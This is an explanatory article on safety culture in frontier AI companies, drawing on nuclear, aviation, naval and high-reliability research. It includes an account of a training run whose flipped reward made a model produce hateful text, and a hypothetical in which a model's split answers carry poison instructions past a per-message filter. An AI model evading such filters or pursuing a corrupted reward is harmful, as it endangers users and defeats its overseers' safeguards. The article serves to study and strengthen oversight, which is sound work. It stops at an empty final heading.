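# Safety culture in AI companies: what it consists of, why it belongs to the organisation, and how it is trained and measured

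## What "safety culture" means and how the idea reached AI companies

A safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, norms and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when safety conflicts with its other aims. Nuclear safety experts coined the term after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Aviation and other hazardous industries adopted it, and researchers now apply it to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

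Suppose an engineer at an AI company is reviewing test results two days before the launch of a new model. On a test of how much the model could help with a cyberattack, it scored well below its predecessor, although it is better at every other kind of programming. The model may be less able to help with attacks, the test software may have broken, or the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. Finding out would take about a week. In one company, the engineer knows whom to call, that person can delay the launch, and nobody brings up the delay at the next pay review. In another, a manager correctly points out that the score is under the limit and suggests investigating after the launch. The engineer may be equally able and equally worried in both companies. The outcome depends on who has the authority to wait, what happened to the last person who raised a doubt, and whether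 colleagues think a launch date can move.

### Chernobyl and the first definitions

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of outside experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but did not define it. Its 1991 report *Safety Culture*, usually cited as INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, both of organisations and of the people in them, that put nuclear safety issues ahead of everything else and get them "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG divided these characteristics into a framework that managers must provide and the response of the staff who work within it. It added that good procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. The panel expected everyone in the industry to say "But this is what we do already", so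 it attached a long list of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself.

INSAG's 1986 report on the accident had relied on Soviet testimony that put almost all the blame on the reactor's operators. In 1992, with more information, INSAG revised this account in a second report for the IAEA. The second report described a design fault in the control rods, which meant that inserting them to shut the reactor down could at first increase its power. Specialists had discovered this at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, three years before the accident, but nobody corrected the fault or made sure that the crews of similar reactors understood it. Some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. INSAG still thought the operators' critical actions were badly judged, but it now traced the accident to a deficient safety culture among the Soviet designers and regulators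 as well as at the plant. A Soviet commission, whose report INSAG printed as an annex, cited psychological studies that had found the Chernobyl staff no better or worse than the staff of other nuclear plants.

The other standard definition comes from a British government committee, the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations. In 1993 it described safety culture as the product of the "individual and group values, attitudes, perceptions, competencies, and patterns of behaviour" that determine how committed an organisation is to managing health and safety, and how well it does so. Human Factors 101's *Safety culture* reproduces the full wording.

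INSAG defined safety culture as something an organisation achieves. A plant that gives safety too little attention lacks one, and "lack" is the word INSAG used of the Soviet nuclear industry. The British committee defined it as something every organisation has, whether good or bad, and SKYbrary's *Safety Culture*, an aviation reference article, similarly allows for positive, negative and neutral ones. The British definition is probably more useful for studying companies, because researchers can use it to describe a company's culture and not just to decide whether it has one. But INSAG's definition includes a standard, which is attention in proportion to significance. That standard works best where people agree on what is significant, as nuclear engineers largely do and people who work on AI largely do not.

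### Schein's three layers

Both definitions mix visible and invisible things. Edgar Schein, a management scholar at MIT, separated them in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010; first published in 1985) by sorting culture into layers according to how visible they are.

The top layer consists of artifacts, such as buildings, meetings, organisation charts, documents and the way people talk to each other. At an AI company, one artifact is the pre-launch review meeting where the testing team presents its results. Schein warns that artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptians used them as tombs, while the Maya used them as both tombs and temples. Similarly, a launch review may be where launches get stopped or a formality held after the decision has been made, and the agenda would look the same in either case.

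The level below artifacts is the values that members profess. AI companies put many of these in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) collects some of them, including the statement that "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". Such a statement may describe how a company acts or how it would like to act, or it may be a rationalisation. Schein's example of a gap between professed values and practice is Hewlett-Packard, which professed teamwork while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

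The deepest layer, which Schein considers the essence of culture, consists of assumptions that members no longer notice they hold. An assumption starts as someone's proposal for handling a problem. If it keeps working, the group eventually forgets that it was ever open to debate. Suppose the first twenty strange test results at an AI company all turned out to be bugs in the test software. Someone had to argue for that explanation the first time, but by the twentieth nobody needs to, and an engineer who wants to delay a launch over the twenty-first looks peculiar. Schein observed that groups tend to dismiss a person who does not share a basic assumption as a foreigner or as crazy. Assumptions can also silence people who know better. In one of Schein's cases, a subordinate can see that the boss's plan will fail but keeps quiet because correcting a superior is unthinkable.

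### Three terms that people confuse with it

Safety climate is what employees say, at one point in time, about how much their organisation values safety. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Schein treated climate as a surface product of a culture's underlying assumptions, and it can change faster than those assumptions do. Survey answers at an AI company might drop sharply in the month after a well-liked safety researcher resigns, even if the company's habits haven't changed. Culture changes more slowly. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) requires the relevant attitudes to be commonly held and relatively stable. Even regulators do not always separate the two. In *Why is organisational culture important?*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive calls a climate survey a snapshot, then a few sentences later recommends its own climate questionnaire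 as an objective measure of safety culture.

A safety management system is the written and formal side of safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Safety Management System (SMS)* describes it as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk", with set procedures and policies for finding hazards and checking that safeguards work. A regulator can order a company to have one, and the FAA is extending its requirement to charter and commuter airlines. It is much less clear how a regulator could order a company to be sincerely committed to safety. SKYbrary gives the example of air traffic control, where staff who believe that the real priority is to keep traffic moving will cut corners whatever the rules require. They learn that belief from their colleagues and, above all, their superiors. The IAEA placed organisations that rely on rules alone at the first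 of three stages of development, where they treat safety as something outsiders demand.

Banks have a "risk culture", which is less like safety culture than the name suggests. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the body that sets international standards for bank supervision, defines it as a bank's norms, attitudes and behaviours towards being aware of risk, taking it and managing it. The definition includes taking risk because lending money is risky. A bank's board decides in advance on a "risk appetite", the amount and kinds of risk the bank will accept in pursuit of its business plan, and a sound risk culture keeps staff within it. A loan officer who refused every borrower who might default would be bad at the job. Nuclear plants also run at some risk, but INSAG wanted safety to override production when the two conflict.

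The difference matters for AI because some of the most detailed proposals borrow from banking. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk culture" and "safety culture" interchangeably and takes its definition from the European Central Bank. It also compares a developer's risk tolerance to a budget, which the developer may "spend" on one capability or another. A bank's board chooses its own risk appetite, but Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the tolerance for AI, as the FAA does when it requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. No regulator had done so when they wrote, so each company had to choose for itself how much risk other people would bear.

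### What a frontier AI company does that could cause harm

An AI model can be dangerous before its launch, as Campos and colleagues point out, whereas an aircraft's dangers begin when it flies. A company's habits therefore matter well before it launches a model.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes an accident at OpenAI. Researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to raise. Overnight, the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody halted the run. The accident did no great harm, but the same kind of fault in a more capable model could cause serious harm.

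Staff then use the model internally, on the company's own code and computers, sometimes long before customers see it. The model might act outside the limits its developers set, or somebody might steal it and copy it as easily as any other file. After release, strangers may also misuse it in ways such as carrying out cyberattacks or getting help with biological weapons, and ordinary failures can happen on a very large scale.

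Companies have written safety frameworks to deal with the most severe of these dangers. A framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for such risks and for what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The most prominent are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta and Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish their own. The frameworks are based on "if-then" rules. In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the company must protect the model against theft to a specified level. In their scheme, a company that cannot meet the requirement has to pause development until it can. They found the companies' actual documents looser, with no defined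 limit on total risk and no systematic search for risks that nobody had yet thought of.

A framework is the closest thing an AI company has to a safety management system, and it has the same weakness. The engineer with the odd result has a score below the threshold, so an if-then rule, read literally, permits the launch.

### How the idea entered writing on AI

Before anyone wrote much about safety culture at AI companies, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied research on high-reliability organisations to AI. These organisations run a hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its complexity would suggest; the classic studies looked at aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electricity grid. Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that people and AI together would have to reach that standard wherever errors could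 be catastrophic. The paper's examples were mostly organisations that use AI, such as police forces and the operators of surgical robots.

The Center for AI Safety applied the argument to AI developers. Its 2023 overview has a separate chapter on organisational risks, because disasters happen even without malice or strong competition. Besides *Challenger* and Chernobyl, it cites the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. The Center's textbook for students, the AI Safety Book, makes the same point in *Organizational Risks*.

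Chernobyl fits the lesson less well than the Center suggests. Both texts attribute the accident largely to an ill-prepared crew and poor safety practice, which is closer to the Soviet account of 1986 than to INSAG's revision of 1992. The overview also presents it as a disaster without outside pressure. There was no foreign competitor, but the IAEA panel listed among the causes a regulator too weak to counter "pressures for production". The case is therefore poor evidence that safety cultures fail even when nobody is in a hurry. It is better evidence that a known fault can go uncorrected for years in an industry full of competent people, which AI companies might find more uncomfortable.

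Also in 2023, David Manheim wrote a preprint on whether AI developers could build a safety culture despite obstacles such as their wide disagreement about the risks. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggested that developers of high-risk AI might have to give evidence of their safety culture, or score well in an independent assessment similar to the IAEA's reviews of nuclear facilities. In 2025, Campos and colleagues made culture one of six components of risk governance. They included it because senior managers make the big decisions, but the people who create and notice risks often work several levels below them, and the managers in between have an incentive to pass on good news.

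By 2026 the argument had reached people who agree on little else about AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) criticise research on AI risk for concentrating on what the systems can do and neglecting whether the institutions building them are prone to drift towards failure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also start from *Challenger* and Three Mile Island and want organisations to treat culture and incentives as engineering concerns. But they reject the Center's preoccupation with catastrophe from future AI, which they think draws attention away from the harm existing systems do. They cite a model that hospitals used to pick out patients for extra care. It used past spending to estimate how ill people were, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent. The developers had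 been worried about bias and still missed the problem. A company that built its whole safety culture around the engineer's cyberattack test could fail to look for this kind of fault at all.

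## The parts of a safety culture

Regulators, industry bodies and researchers have all listed what a safety culture contains. Their lists vary in length and vocabulary, but most of the items concern whether people notice bad news, pass it on, act on it and remember it.

### What the nuclear industry looks for

In 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants in the United States, adopted a list of nine traits of a positive safety culture in its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*. In such a culture, leaders show their commitment to safety in their decisions and actions, and individuals take personal responsibility for it. People identify problems promptly and correct them in proportion to their significance. They plan and control their work so that it stays safe, look for chances to learn, keep a focus on safety when they communicate, and treat each other with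 trust and respect. They can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. They also have a questioning attitude, which means they check assumptions and anomalies before continuing their work, and stop when they are unsure.

Most of this is hard to disagree with but also hard to apply. *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012), from the American industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is more specific. It keeps the nine traits, adds decision-making as a tenth, and breaks each into attributes. These include that staff record problems even when they look minor and can raise concerns without going through their own managers. One identifiable person answers for each safety decision, and leaders provide enough people and equipment. The most demanding attribute is that staff should establish that an action is safe before going ahead, rather than going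 ahead until somebody establishes that it is unsafe. The manager who wanted to launch because the odd cyberattack score was under the limit was applying the opposite rule.

### Why reporting depends on a fair rule about blame

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, divided safety culture into five smaller cultures. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) briefly defines each one. In an informed culture, the people who run a system know the current state of everything that determines its safety. In a reporting culture, they are willing to report their own errors and near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In a just culture, they trust that honest errors and reports will go unpunished, and they know which acts will be punished. In a flexible culture, the organisation can drop its usual hierarchy when things get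 busy or dangerous. In a learning culture, it draws the right conclusions from its reports and makes major reforms.

The parts of a safety culture depend on each other. Reason (1998) pointed out in *Achieving a safe culture* that the safest industries have too few accidents to learn from. The fatal accident rate in commercial aviation had stayed at about one per million departures for 25 years, so differences between years were mostly due to chance. To know how safe it is, an airline needs to hear about near misses. Often only the people involved know about them, and they will keep quiet if they expect punishment. A just culture therefore has to come before a reporting culture, and a reporting culture before an informed one.

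Reason thought that punishing nobody was neither feasible nor desirable. Staff usually know which colleagues habitually bend the rules and are most at risk from that behaviour themselves, so management loses credibility if it does nothing.

Reason illustrated the difficulty with an example partly borrowed from the safety consultant David Marx, in which three aircraft technicians missed the same dangerous crack in a fuselage at night. The first used a work stand and bright lights, as the airline required. The second walked underneath with a torch to save effort. The third also used a torch, but only because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights, the shift was short-handed and the aircraft was about to leave. A manager who punishes bad outcomes would punish all three, while one who punishes rule-breaking would punish the two with torches. Reason blamed only the technician who was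 saving effort, and held the airline responsible for the one without equipment. An engineer at an AI company who skips half of a safety test because no computing power is free before the deadline is in much the same position as the third technician.

For less clear cases, Reason recommended a "substitution test" devised by an airline captain, Neil Johnston. If someone else with the same job, training and experience, seeing events as they appeared at the time, would probably have done the same thing, blaming the individual achieves nothing. Reason wanted colleagues as well as managers to make this judgement. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's report, he wrote that aviation organisations that had begun drawing such lines judged only around 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. If that is right, a company can promise not to punish most errors without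 excusing recklessness.

### Catching trouble while it is small

Reason's account of reporting starts with a person who already knows that something went wrong. Research on high-reliability organisations focuses more on how people notice problems. Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that this research began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Researchers still dispute whether these organisations avoid accidents. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) reduced the organisations' practices to five habits and used a fire to explain them.

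In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico set a controlled fire to clear 300 acres of hazardous vegetation. It escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and caused $1 billion of damage. Each habit could have helped:

- **Preoccupation with failure** means treating a small lapse as a symptom of something larger. Early on, the crew could not put out the inner edge of the strip they were burning around the site, so they let it burn. The fire was more active than anyone had planned for, and they had now lost the option of calling it off.
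- **Reluctance to simplify** means distrusting neat summaries. The crew's leader had rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale that someone had posted online by mistake. The correct scale would have rated it moderate to high, and he was not qualified to lead a high-complexity burn.
- **Sensitivity to operations** means paying attention to the people doing the work. A dispatcher refused to send a fresh crew until the leader declared that the fire had escaped. The leader wanted the crew in order to stop it escaping.
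- **Commitment to resilience** means keeping the capacity to recover from errors. By the time help came, the remaining firefighters had been working for nearly thirty hours.
- **Deference to expertise** means letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. At three in the morning, the dispatcher had put off the leader's first request until a supervisor came in at seven.

### What happens to the messenger

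The sociologist Ron Westrum devised a scale based on how organisations treat bad news. Geraghty's *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies* reproduces his table, which has three columns. Pathological organisations revolve around power and "shoot" the messenger. Bureaucratic ones revolve around rules and neglect the messenger. Generative ones revolve around performance and train people to be messengers. When something fails, a pathological organisation looks for a scapegoat, a bureaucratic one for justice and a generative one for an explanation. Placing justice in the middle column is consistent with Reason's emphasis on it, because he valued just treatment mainly for getting people to talk, which makes an explanation possible.

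*Applying the lessons of high risk industries to health care* (Hudson, 2003) extended Westrum's scale to five steps. In a pathological organisation, nobody cares about safety as long as the regulator doesn't catch them. A reactive organisation takes safety seriously after each accident. A calculative one has systems for managing every hazard and collects a lot of data, but managers impose safety on a workforce that doesn't seek it. In a proactive organisation, the workforce starts to take the initiative, and in a generative one, everyone takes part and stays uneasy even when things are going well. Hudson renamed Westrum's bureaucratic stage "calculative" partly because people would rather be called calculative than bureaucratic.

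An AI company would be calculative if it had a detailed safety framework and dozens of automated tests but no habit of asking what the results mean. It could also rank lower on the scale than its documents suggest. Kroll and colleagues found that cultures of "no bad news" and relentless rush work were widespread in information technology, and warned that people can come to perform risk management as an end in itself.

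### Five functions

Most of the items on these lists serve one of five functions. People notice that something is wrong, they report it, someone decides what to do, and the organisation learns from what happened. The fifth function belongs to leaders, who fund the other four and protect them even when that means giving something up.

| Function | NRC and INPO | Reason | Weick and Sutcliffe | In an AI company |
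|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Questioning attitude; identifying problems | Informed culture | Preoccupation with failure; reluctance to simplify; sensitivity to operations | A log of anomalies, including those in tests the model passed |
| Reporting | Freedom to raise concerns; respect; communication | Reporting and just cultures | Part of preoccupation with failure | Near-miss reports that go outside the author's chain of command |
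| Deciding | Decision-making (INPO only); personal accountability; work processes | Flexible culture | Deference to expertise; resilience | A launch review that can postpone the launch |
| Learning | Continuous learning; correcting problems | Learning culture | Part of preoccupation with failure | Incident reviews that look for causes before culprits |
| Leadership | Leaders' decisions and behaviour | No separate item | No separate item | Staff and computing power set aside for safety work |

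Only the nuclear lists treat leadership as a separate item. Reason thought it mattered, as did Weick and Sutcliffe, but a reader could adopt all their headings without asking who will fund the safety work.

The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because their makers borrowed from each other. INPO aligned its terms with the NRC's, and NRC staff and the industry agreed on a common language at public workshops between 2011 and 2013. Hudson started from Reason's list, added wariness, and treated "generative" as almost another name for "high-reliability". Reason also drew on the high-reliability studies, for example in *Human error* (2000).

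### A drop in the refusal rate

Suppose an AI company is a week from releasing a model. One of its tests measures the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model declines. The previous model refused 98% of them, and the new one refuses 91%. The company requires at least 90%. Nobody knows why the rate fell. A late round of training may have weakened the model's safeguards, or the software that counts refusals may have changed. Or the model may have improved by answering some of the requests harmlessly instead of declining them.

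In a company where the functions work, the engineer who runs the test logs the drop, because staff there log any large change they can't explain, even in a passing score. The report goes to a small team outside the product group, which replies that afternoon. The designers of two successful aviation reporting systems found that quick feedback encourages people to report, and so do confidentiality, simple forms and separating the people who collect reports from those who impose discipline. At the launch review, the person responsible for the decision asks the product team to show that the drop is harmless. They can't, so she uses her stop authority, the recognised power to halt a release on safety grounds. Two researchers then run the old model through the new counting software and read several hundred answers. They find that the software works correctly, but that some training data a colleague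 added late, to make the model less preachy, has also taught it to answer questions about making poisons.

The team removes the data, retrains the model and launches nine days late. Afterwards, the company reviews how anyone could change the training data after the last full safety test, and starts repeating the test after every such change. The colleague who added the data explains what happened and is not penalised. All of this was possible only because the leaders had kept two researchers and some computing power in reserve, and had warned the sales team that the date might move.

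In a company where the functions fail, the dashboard shows 91% as a green tick. An engineer happens to look at the raw figures and mentions the drop to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. The manager remembers that the last few dips were faults in the counting software and says this is probably another. The engineer knows of nobody else to tell. The launch reviewers see a slide full of green ticks and approve the release in ten minutes. The only two people who could investigate the drop are busy with another product, and all the computing power is booked. Three weeks later, a newspaper prints the model's instructions for making a poison. The company finds out who added the data and moves that person to another team. Everyone else learns to keep quiet about late changes, and the gap in the testing remains.

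A failure in one function would have been enough to lose the warning. For example, a company could keep excellent anomaly logs that nobody reads during the launch review. But if the drop really had been a fault in the counting software, the careless company would have launched safely and on time, and would have looked better run than the careful one.

### SUBSAFE, a working model

The US Navy gives several of these functions to separate offices, in a programme called SUBSAFE. The submarine *Thresher* sank on a test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks at least one of the submarine's brazed pipe joints probably gave way. About 3,000 of these joints were exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At the last overhaul, inspectors had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on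 condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found that 14% of those were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints overall.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE less than two months later. Its narrow purpose is to make sure that a submarine stays watertight and can recover from flooding. A programme manager looks after cost and schedule, an independent technical authority sets the standards and approves any exceptions, and an independent safety office audits the work. The official who certifies a submarine for sea must also hear and resolve any dissent. Certification requires signed records of each piece of work and each test, and the Navy will not certify work without them, however well it was done.

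In the U.S. Navy's submarine safety training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the instructors remind them that people were dying as it was made. Duryea adds in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture* that everyone from entry-level workers to three-star admirals has to pass an exam each year.

*Reflections on safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website by a former spacecraft engineer, recommends SUBSAFE as a model for developers of general-purpose AI. Its division of powers would transfer fairly easily. A product team could control the launch date while a separate group set the test standards and another checked the evidence. The standards would be harder to transfer, because nobody can yet define a safe AI model as exactly as naval engineers can define "watertight". An AI company could still apply the method to narrower requirements, such as protecting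 a model against theft or repeating the safety tests after each change.

### Do the lists describe causes?

A sceptic could say that researchers make these lists by writing down what staff do at organisations with few accidents and calling it the cause. Lists built from failures have a similar weakness. The NRC issued a policy on raising concerns in 1996, after a nuclear plant retaliated against whistleblowers, and INPO reports that shortfalls in the traits it lists contribute to events at plants. But to know how much a shortfall matters, researchers would also have to count the plants that had the same shortfall and no event.

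Weick and Sutcliffe's analysis of the fire shows how easily hindsight can fit a principle to an outcome. They argue that the dispatcher deferred too little to the expert on the mountain. They suggest that the firefighters may have deferred too much to a famous colleague who took over the next morning, and stopped trusting their own observations. Both may be true, but if both too little and too much deference can explain a disaster, the principle would not have been much help in predicting it. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* makes a related complaint, that research in this field oversimplifies the processes that undermine its own recommendations.

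An organisation can also be safe without having everything on the lists. In Hudson's account, commercial aviation became safe through good attitudes, though it managed risk rather haphazardly, while the oil and gas industry became safe through strict management systems, despite a lingering macho culture. Each industry achieved a very good safety record with about half of the elements on the lists.

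Some parts nevertheless have support beyond the example of successful organisations. The case for just culture, for instance, rests partly on what causes errors. Reason cited a 1985 INPO survey that traced about 60% of human performance problems in nuclear power to inadequate or unworkable procedures. That figure depends on investigators' judgements, but if it is roughly right, punishing individuals would leave most of the causes in place.

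The link from reporting to safety is harder to demonstrate. Dekker and Laursen describe a review of 58 studies of safety interventions in several industries, which could not show effects on organisational learning because of confounding factors. They add that serious accidents in very safe systems are too rare for accident counts to prove learning. Reporting may still improve safety, but this evidence does not support a figure for how much.

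Some of the support for Westrum's scale comes from software. Fenton, in *Westrum's Organizational Cultures Are Vital but Misunderstood*, notes that DORA, a long-running research programme on software organisations, has found over several years that a generative culture is associated with better performance. Software companies resemble AI companies more than submarines do, but a company can perform well and still cause harm.

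SUBSAFE has the most striking record. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the forty years before Sullivan's testimony it lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Sullivan testified that the evidence points to a cause the programme would not have prevented. He represented the Navy, but his account makes SUBSAFE look less important, so he had little reason to invent it. *Reflections on safety* instead blames the Navy's decision to skip certification under schedule pressure, more or less treating the *Scorpion* as a control case. The comparison with earlier decades is rough because submarines changed a great deal in that time.

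The programme's history in the 1980s is better evidence, at least for independent audits. After two decades without losing a certified submarine, the Navy set up a separate audit office and had senior engineers review the whole programme. They found complacency, and staff who had begun to treat firm standards as goals. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014) still listed complacency among the programme's main challenges, along with ignorance and arrogance. It is impossible to know whether the audits prevented a sinking, but they found a decline that was not visible in the accident record.

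A safety culture also needs funding. If explaining a drop in the refusal rate takes two researchers several days, and the company has no researchers to spare, nobody will explain it before the launch, even if everyone has a good attitude.

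## Why safety is treated as a property of the organisation

Safety researchers commonly treat safety as a property of the organisation that runs a technology, and only secondarily as a matter of who works there. The argument has four steps:

1. Accidents can happen even when every component, human or technical, does what its specification requires.
2. What individuals notice and do depends on the information, incentives and authority that the organisation gives them.
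3. Replacing the individuals leaves the hazard in place.
4. So anyone who wants to assess or improve safety has to work at the level of the organisation.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if any fault occurred. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and froze the settings. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so it stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

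Every part of the plant had worked as specified. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), uses the accident to argue that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and can't be determined by examining each part alone. An engineer can test a single valve for reliability, which is the probability that it keeps doing what its specification says, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it is connected to. A valve that always opens when the power fails might be safe on a cooling pipe and lethal on a tank of poison. A reliable system can also be very dangerous. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that reactors of the Chernobyl design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years.

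Leveson explains such accidents as failures of control. The designers of a system start with constraints, such as a pressure that a reactor must never exceed. A controller, which may be a computer program, an operator or a manager, then has to enforce each constraint. In Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), each controller acts on the process, receives feedback and keeps a model of the state of the process. Accidents happen when the controls don't enforce the constraints, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality.

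An explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014 fits this account well. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. A protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as it was designed to do, and this trapped the gas in the reactor. The reactor exploded even though none of the protective devices had failed.

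Something similar could happen at an AI company whose model, filter and review process are each sound. Suppose the model can discuss pesticide chemistry in detail because farmers and toxicologists need it to. Its developers rely on a filter to block any message that contains complete instructions for making a poison, and the filter does this almost perfectly in tests. Each week, a review team checks the blocked messages for mistakes. The team must also approve any change to the filter.

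Then another team finds that customers dislike long answers and trains the model to split them into short messages. The new version passes all its tests. But a patient user can now collect complete instructions over eight messages, none of which contains enough to trigger the filter. The reviewers notice that the filter is blocking fewer messages and reasonably take this as good news. Nobody asks them to approve the new version, because the filter hasn't changed.

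The constraint was that no user should obtain complete instructions, but the filter enforced it only within single messages. The difference didn't matter until the model's style changed. A more accurate filter or more diligent reviewers would not have helped much. Somebody needed to be responsible for the original constraint and to hear about every change that might affect it.

The filter's specification was adequate when it was written, but another team's decision made it inadequate, so the fault did not originate in the specification. Testing the filter against its specification would never have revealed the problem.

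It is less clear how common such accidents are. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who called them "system accidents", says in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that they are rare and that ordinary component failures cause far more accidents. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* because designers, managers and workers all made large, avoidable mistakes. Kroll and colleagues, however, use Chernobyl as a leading example of an accident without a failed component. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Perrow's system accidents involve several small failures that interact, while Leveson's need not involve any.

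Leveson thinks most accidents involving software are system accidents, because the software usually does exactly what its programmers intended. But nobody writes down an AI model's behaviour line by line, so it can surprise its developers on its own as well as in combination with other things. The argument for treating safety as a property of the organisation doesn't depend much on how common system accidents are. If avoidable mistakes by managers caused Bhopal, that is also a reason to examine the organisation.

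### What people know and are able to do

The operators at Moerdijk turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot, and they didn't respond to the alarms. What they knew explains these actions better than incompetence does. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. They expected alarms during a restart. They had no training in restarting the plant, and their written instructions came from fellow operators who lacked the experience to write them. Like the plant's designers, they believed a runaway reaction was impossible.

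People can also make sensible decisions that are dangerous in combination. Leveson points out that nobody can judge whether a decision is safe when its safety depends on what people in other departments are deciding. The team that shortened the model's answers was in this position.

After an accident, however, investigators can almost always find somebody to blame. Investigations attribute 70–80% of accidents to operator error. Leveson finds this unsurprising because staff regularly depart from written procedures to get their work done, so there is usually a broken rule to find. Workers who want to put pressure on management without going on strike sometimes follow every rule to the letter, which can bring a workplace close to a standstill.

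The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car's automated driving system failed to recognise a cyclist and the car struck and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

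The driver's job was to watch a machine drive and take over if it made a mistake. People are generally bad at this, because they become complacent and lose track of the situation when they are not in control. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the problem in 1983. Under Johnston's substitution test, the driver still deserves some blame unless another driver in the same seat would probably have missed the cyclist too. But a company that depends on unbroken attention from someone with almost nothing to do has a weak safeguard, however carefully it chooses its drivers.

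AI companies can create similar jobs by putting a "human in the loop". A reviewer who has to approve three hundred AI-written code changes a day has the authority to reject any of them but not enough time to work out which ones to reject. If a bad change gets through, the reviewer will be on record as having approved it.

### Whether different people would have done better

Before the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, different crews at the company's other installations had faced the same hazard with the new catalyst. They had similar incidents, but special conditions prevented an explosion.

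The case of Bhopal is more speculative. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant there killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by Perrow's figures. The immediate trigger was that a worker washing pipes left out a disk that should have sealed one of them off. By then, the company had turned off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. Leveson concludes that if the worker had remembered the disk, something else would have caused an accident, though nobody can check that. Perrow observes that hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential for catastrophe have run for decades without another Bhopal. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly in the wrong circumstances.

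Even if replacing people leaves the hazard in place, another accident may not follow soon, which makes the hazard easier to overlook. A company that dismisses someone after a near miss will probably have several years without an accident, and may conclude that the dismissal worked.

The premise is weakest for people at the top. A new chief executive might remove a hazard that no new engineer could, but would do so by changing the organisation, for example by revising the bonus scheme and letting the safety team delay launches.

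All this supports the modest conclusion that checking people or components one at a time is not enough, though it doesn't show that such checks are useless. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to examine a company's practices as a whole, because risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and tests of isolated models can miss it.

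The same reasoning also applies outside the company. At Moerdijk, Dutch inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right documents, and they tolerated behaviour they might have treated as violations. The organisation is a practical focus because it decides whether to restart a reactor or launch a model, but regulators, customers and competitors create some of its incentives.

### Two experiments with AI agents

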